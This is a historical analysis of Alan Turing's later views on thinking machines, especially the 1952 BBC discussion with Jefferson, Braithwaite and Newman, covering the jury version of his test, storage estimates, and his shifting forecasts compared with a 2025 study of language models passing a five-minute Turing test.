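Daylight gives a reason to doubt that Turing changed his mind. He reads Turing as having always been an idealist, influenced by Eddington, rather than the materialist Hodges describes, and as not believing that Turing machines capture everything in the real world. The Eddington sentence would then express a doubt Turing had held since his youth. Daylight notes that in 1936 Turing also defined "choice machines", which stop and wait for a decision from outside, and that in 1948 he stressed how much people are shaped by interference from their surroundings. But Turing could hold both ideas without believing that the brain does anything beyond computation, and his readiness to use the digits of π in place of real chance suggests that he saw no need for anything more.

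### The passage on Gödel that is not in the talk

Hodges also thinks Turing was less sure of himself in 1951 because of how he discussed Gödel's theorem, but the script of the 1951 broadcast does not mention Gödel. Hodges was probably thinking of the '51 Society talk. In the Hamburg lecture, he said that Turing raised the theorem in the broadcast and argued, with "less assertiveness than in 1950", that the possibility of mistakes disposes of the problem. Because Turing put such difficult material into a popular broadcast, Hodges inferred that he thought it important for everyone. The Stanford entry repeats that Turing dealt with Gödel "rather less certainly" in the broadcast.

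In the '51 Society talk Turing grants that, by Gödel's theorem, any given machine will sometimes fail to answer a question that a mathematician could answer. He then says that the machine is reliable while the mathematician makes mistakes, and that these mistakes come with the ability to sometimes hit on an entirely new method. He argues that people could build machines that imitate the mind very closely, mistakes included. He had been using this argument since 1947. In 1950 he had added that nobody had proved the human intellect to be free of such limits, but in this talk he accepts the mathematician's advantage, a small concession that applies only to machines that never make mistakes.

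So the 1951 talk no longer supports the claim that Turing had become less certain about Gödel, and the '51 Society talk gives it little support. Hodges's one other piece of evidence is a popular article from 1954, in which Turing concluded from Gödel's theorem that people must interpret formal systems with "common sense". Hodges thinks this is a rather lame conclusion for someone who believed he had solved the problem. His point about broadcasting may also hold, if Copeland is right that the '51 Society talk was broadcast on the Home Service.

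The comparison with Penrose is weakened more, because Turing discussed Gödel's theorem and quantum mechanics on separate occasions. Hodges thought it significant that Turing had picked out these two topics, Penrose's main subjects, as the most awkward questions in a single talk. The reading of the Eddington sentence does not depend on this, since Hodges's argument from reduction to Turing's late physics does not use Gödel's theorem.

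## What did the 1952 discussion add, and how confident does Turing sound in it?

In the 1952 discussion, the four speakers talked mostly about how a machine might learn and what it would have to do before people agreed that it was thinking. Nobody mentioned quantum mechanics, which Turing had discussed in his previous broadcast on thinking machines, or Eddington or Gödel. Turing also described a new version of his test and said that a machine would need at least a hundred years to stand a chance in it. Eight months earlier he had thought success probable by the end of the century.

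The printed text may differ a little from what listeners heard. Copeland took it from a typescript at King's College with a note that the BBC's Talks Department had not checked it against the broadcast. Proudfoot reports in IEEE Spectrum that Turing's biggest change to the script was to his remarks on analogy, but the words she quotes about the test and its date match the printed text.

### Four views of what thinking requires

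Jefferson and Turing had been at odds since 9 June 1949, when Jefferson gave the Lister Oration, a lecture at the Royal College of Surgeons. He said that when we hear that wireless valves (the electronic components of early computers) can think, "we may despair of language". Gonçalves explains in *Can machines think?* (2022) that Jefferson would not credit a machine with thought until it could write a sonnet and feel its significance. *The Times* asked Turing for a reply, and he gave a fuller one in his 1950 paper. He argued that we cannot feel other people's thoughts either, so we judge people by what they say and do, and we should judge machines the same way.

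In the discussion, Jefferson relied less on consciousness and more on the body. He called man "essentially a chemical machine", whose thinking depended on hunger, tiredness, sexual urges and emotion. A computer had none of these, so he considered it mentally simple, however complicated its structure. But by calling man a machine, he accepted the assumption that Turing had left undefended in the 1951 talk.

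Braithwaite, a Cambridge philosopher of science, led the discussion. He thought a machine might need something like desires before it could learn as people do. Newman preferred to talk about existing computers. He mostly took Turing's side but also raised some of the hardest practical questions.

### A jury instead of an interrogator

Turing did not want to define thinking. He said that if he had to, he could only call it "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head". He thought it more useful to decide which properties of a brain mattered. A brain has the consistency of cold porridge, he said, but a machine's hardness was no reason to refuse to call it a brain. He proposed his test for this purpose and suggested the label "Grade A" for machines that passed, to avoid assuming that they were thinking.

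The 1952 version replaces the single interrogator of 1950, who questions a machine and a human together, with a jury that questions one contestant at a time. Each jury judges many times, and the contestant is sometimes a man, so the jurors cannot simply answer "machine" every time. They must not be experts on machines, but they may ask or say whatever they like. The machine may pause before answering or make spelling mistakes to seem more human. It passes if it fools "a considerable proportion" of the jury.

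Copeland prefers the 1950 version because jurors who meet one contestant at a time are so determined not to be fooled that they misjudge people. He cites the January 2000 contest for the Loebner Prize, an annual competition based on Turing's test. The judges mistook people for computers ten times and never mistook a computer for a person. In the 1950 version, the interrogator knows that one of the two contestants is human, so mistaking the person for a machine would also mean mistaking the machine for the person.

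### Learning and wanting

Jefferson asked whether a machine could improve with practice, like a man who often has to look up trains. Newman described a program for a chess problem in which White must force checkmate in two moves. The machine picks a first move at random and works out everything that could follow. If the move fails, the machine reports this and stops. If it works, the machine prints it and replaces the program's instruction to choose at random with an instruction to try that move. From then on it solves the problem at once, even though the programmer never knew the answer. Newman thought this "can fairly be called learning". The program stores only one answer, however, and Jefferson, though he agreed with Newman, added that people go on to apply what they have learnt to other problems.

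Turing had tried teaching a machine, and it learnt so slowly that he had to intervene a great deal to get any results. Jefferson asked, "But who was learning, you or the machine?" Turing supposed they both were. He hoped for a snowball effect, in which everything the machine learnt would make the next thing easier to learn, until it began to do things its teacher had planned to teach it but had not yet reached.

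Braithwaite saw a greater difficulty in building a machine that could adjust to almost any feature of its surroundings, as people and animals can. Engineers could easily build one that adjusts to a single feature, as a thermostat does to temperature. People and animals attend to what interests them, and their interests depend on their appetites. Braithwaite therefore suggested that a machine would need something like appetites to learn from experience in general. It might need emotions too, since fear, for example, makes a person think about a danger that habit cannot deal with.

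Turing replied only about emotions. He expected something like emotions to appear as a by-product of teaching, and thought teachers would be more interested in curbing the machine's tantrums than in encouraging them. He did not say what would make a machine attend to one thing and ignore another. He also did not mention the pleasure and pain keys from the '51 Society talk, which might have given him the start of an answer. Braithwaite then dropped his objection, saying that a machine's appetites were "not properly our concern today".

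### New ideas and Newman's test

Newman asked how a machine could invent a concept its programmer did not have, such as the general idea of number. The ancient Greeks used different words for whole numbers and for the numbers that measure lengths, and had no single idea to cover both. Turing suggested that a machine could combine words more or less at random and give each combination marks for merit. He admitted this would be "shockingly slow", but it could start with easy cases, such as grouping rain, hail, snow and sleet as "precipitation". He did not explain how to award the marks, which is most of the difficulty.

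Braithwaite doubted that a machine could notice a vague likeness that nobody had programmed it to look for. Turing replied that someone who cannot see why "not not green" means green may understand when told that it is like crossing the road twice, which brings you back to where you started. He guessed that the brain saves parts by using the same ones for two sets of ideas with the same logical pattern, so the remark about the road can reach parts that talk of "nots" failed to reach. If something like this happens in the brain, he said, a computer could do it too. Jefferson objected that nobody had explained this in terms of brain cells, and Turing conceded that he had left "a great deal to the imagination".

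Turing doubted that a fuller explanation would satisfy his critics. Once people can see how a mental process works, he said, they regard it as "unimaginative donkey-work" and stop calling it thinking. This tempted him to define thinking as the mental processes "that we don't understand". On that definition, making a thinking machine would mean making one that does interesting things without our quite understanding how.

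Newman agreed that people are disappointed to learn that computers only add, multiply and use the results to decide what to do next. He compared this disappointment to looking through binoculars at Ravenna's church mosaics and complaining that they are only coloured stones and cement. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that simple steps can never add up to thought, but it does not show that a computer's steps will ever do so.

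Near the end, Newman looked for the task closest to ordinary calculation that existing machines perhaps could not do, and chose solving mathematical problems "for which no method is known". A chess program can try one move after another at random, but a good mathematician's ideas come already selected, so one of the first few has a fair chance of working. Newman believed that if a machine could imitate this "sudden pounce on an idea", everyone would agree that it had begun to think.

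Copeland names this "Newman's test" but describes it as solving a problem for which no effective method exists. Newman's own wording is less demanding because it requires only that no method be known, and one may still be found. He was already thinking along these lines in October 1949, when he asked at a Manchester seminar whether a machine could have produced Gödel's original paper, according to notes published as the work of Turing and others in *The Mind and the Computing Machine*.

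### How large and how fast a machine

Braithwaite asked how the computer compared with the brain in size. Turing said the Manchester machine could store half a million digits, and suggested treating each digit as equivalent to one nerve cell. Jefferson put the number of brain cells at ten to fifteen thousand million, so he concluded that it would take at least 20,000 such machines to match a brain.

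Turing had given two smaller figures in earlier years, and the half-million figure makes it possible to compare them:

| Year | What the estimate is for | Binary digits | Equivalent in Manchester machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Playing the imitation game for five minutes | About 1,000 million | About 2,000 |
| 1951 | Imitating something as complicated as a brain | At least 50 million | At least 100 |
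| 1952 | One digit for each nerve cell (Jefferson's count) | 10,000 to 15,000 million | 20,000 to 30,000 |

The figures do not show Turing becoming steadily more or less hopeful. The 1951 figure is a minimum, and the 1952 figure depends on Jefferson's count of brain cells, though Turing may not have thought most of those cells necessary for the test. Hodges gives Turing's 1950 estimate as a thousand million digits in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy but as ten thousand million in The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *The Turing Test, 1950*. The larger number is probably a slip, since in the 1950 paper it is the lowest estimate for the whole brain.

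Jefferson thought that size was not the only problem, because a huge computer would have "too much logic" to think like a person. Turing disagreed, saying that if any machine could do a task at all, their first computer could do it with enough extra storage. He was repeating his argument from universality, but this time he did not add that the brain must be predictable. The omission is weak evidence that he had stopped worrying about Eddington's objection, since "If any machine can do it at all" leaves room for it.

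Newman was more worried about speed. He said that in an hour or two he could write a program to find the best move in chess by analysing every possible game, but that it would take thousands of millions of years to run. He thought engineers were very unlikely to ever make computers more than one or two thousand times faster. An ordinary laptop is now millions of times faster than the Manchester machine.

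Proudfoot uses Newman's remark to defend the test against the objection that a machine could pass by searching a vast store of ready-made conversations, without thinking. But Newman was talking about chess, and he had said earlier that the jury may not criticise a machine's method and must judge it on correct answers "found reasonably quickly". A fast enough search would satisfy that rule.

Turing agreed that time was the real technical difficulty. He said that without the example of the brain, one might think it hopeless to try, but brains do these things in a reasonable time, so the difficulties "may not really be so bad as they now seem". This is one of his most hopeful remarks in the discussion. Quantum mechanics would have mattered most here, because the brain's speed is encouraging only if the brain works in a way that a computer can copy.

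### From fifty years to a hundred

Turing first gave a date for machine conversation in a November 1946 interview with *The Daily Telegraph*. Gonçalves quotes the newspaper's summary, which is vaguer than Turing's later forecasts.

| Year | Date of success | What the machine would achieve | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | "Possibly in 30 years" | It would be as easy to ask a machine a question as to ask a man | None given |
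| 1950 | In about fifty years | An average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly | Five minutes of questions |
| 1951 | "Probable" by the end of the century | It would be "extremely difficult" to guess whether a man or a machine was answering | Typed questions, no time limit given |
| 1952 | In at least 100 years | It would "stand any chance" in the test | No questions barred, no time limit given |

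The wording in the last row is Newman's. He said it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, and Turing answered, "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say."

The 1950 and 1952 forecasts differ mostly because the 1952 test is harder. The 1950 forecast gives the interrogator only five minutes and lets him be right seven times out of ten. Copeland also thinks the 1952 forecast concerns a more substantial success. Newman had just said he might like to make up some of the questions, and he was the sort of expert Turing wanted to keep off the jury. The phrase "no questions barred" explains less of the difference, since the interrogator in the 1950 paper could already ask about anything from chess to poetry.

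A harder test explains the change since the 1951 talk less well. *Can Digital Computers Think?* set no time limit either, and its standard was already high, since the machine had to be "extremely difficult" to tell from a man. Yet eight months later Turing put success at least fifty years further off. His slow progress in teaching a machine may have made him more cautious, or he may have chosen round numbers without much thought. He still discussed when a machine might succeed, and gave no sign of thinking it never could.

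The 1950 forecast came true about 25 years late. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had interrogators exchange typed messages with a person and a computer program at the same time. After five minutes, the interrogators had to say which was human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a human-like persona, interrogators chose it as the human 73 per cent of the time, so they were right only 27 per cent of the time, far below the 70 per cent limit in Turing's forecast.

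Turing greatly underestimated the storage, however. Meta's Llama 3.1, another program in the experiment, fooled interrogators 56 per cent of the time with the same instructions. Its 405 billion numbers take up about 6.5 trillion binary digits at the usual 16 digits each, some 6,500 times his 1950 estimate.

A five-minute conversation cannot show how a machine would do against a determined jury with unlimited time. But if Turing meant that no machine would stand *any* chance before 2052, he was too pessimistic, because the interrogators in 2025 chose their own questions and still usually mistook the machine for the human.

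### Did he sound sure of himself?

Jefferson told Turing during the discussion that he had spoken "with great confidence" about what he was going to be able to do. But Turing had just admitted how badly his teaching experiments had gone, and had introduced his hopes with "one hopes" and "I am inclined to believe". Jefferson was also leading up to his own point that since the time of Descartes people had been promising an artificial man within a few years, "perhaps 3 or 4 or maybe 50".

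Turing's mother remembered the broadcast similarly, writing in *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery* that he "vigorously maintained" that machines could be said to think, with "some mild support" from Newman. She was right about Newman, but in the printed text Turing never says outright that machines can think. After describing his test, he said he was not claiming "at present" that machines could or could not pass it. He only wanted the others to agree to discuss whether they could. This opened the debate fairly, and he spent the rest of it explaining how a machine might do what his critics thought impossible.

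Jefferson conceded more than his reputation as Turing's opponent suggests. Near the end he allowed that the result of a computer's work "has to be conceded as thought", though he denied that the machine was a copy of any part of the brain and still believed that man was "the one with the ideas".

### What Hodges makes of the discussion

Hodges says little about the 1952 discussion in his later accounts. He gives it one sentence on the Scrapbook page, adding that both broadcasts have "further points of interest", and omits it from the list of Turing's works in the Stanford entry. Yet he also writes on the Scrapbook page that Turing held his view of machine intelligence "most fully and confidently" in 1950. The hundred-year forecast supports this claim better than the remarks on Gödel that Hodges relies on, but he does not use it on that page.

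Proudfoot objects that Hodges's 1983 biography, like many other accounts, treats the test as an operational definition of thinking, one that defines thinking by the result of a test. She points out that Turing told his listeners in the discussion that he did not want to give a definition. He also said that asking whether machines could pass was "not the same" as asking whether they think, which supports her. The discussion supports Hodges on another point. He recalls on the Scrapbook page that the biography stressed Turing's doubts about where to draw the line between thinking and living. Braithwaite and Jefferson pressed Turing on this when they brought in appetites and emotions, and he never drew the line clearly.

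In the Stanford entry, Hodges calls Jefferson a "second-rank target" for the 1950 paper and says that the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's views on the mind would have been a more serious place to start. This is a reasonable judgement of the philosophy, and in 1952 Braithwaite's question about attention was harder to answer than most of what Jefferson said. But Gonçalves argues that Turing wrote the paper largely to answer people who had challenged him, including Jefferson and Hartree. If so, Turing answered Jefferson because Jefferson had publicly attacked the idea of thinking machines.

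Hodges also says that Turing presented the 1950 paper's claim that computation is enough to explain the mind "more as a hypothesis, even a manifesto" than as something he argued in detail. Gandy, who remembered Turing giggling as he read parts of the paper aloud, likewise said that Turing meant it less as a deep contribution to philosophy than "as propaganda". Turing called his forecasts conjectures and thought them useful because they suggest lines of research. Someone writing to persuade has reason to choose the earliest date he can believe in, so Turing's 1950 forecast of fifty years may have been more hopeful than what he would have told Newman in private.
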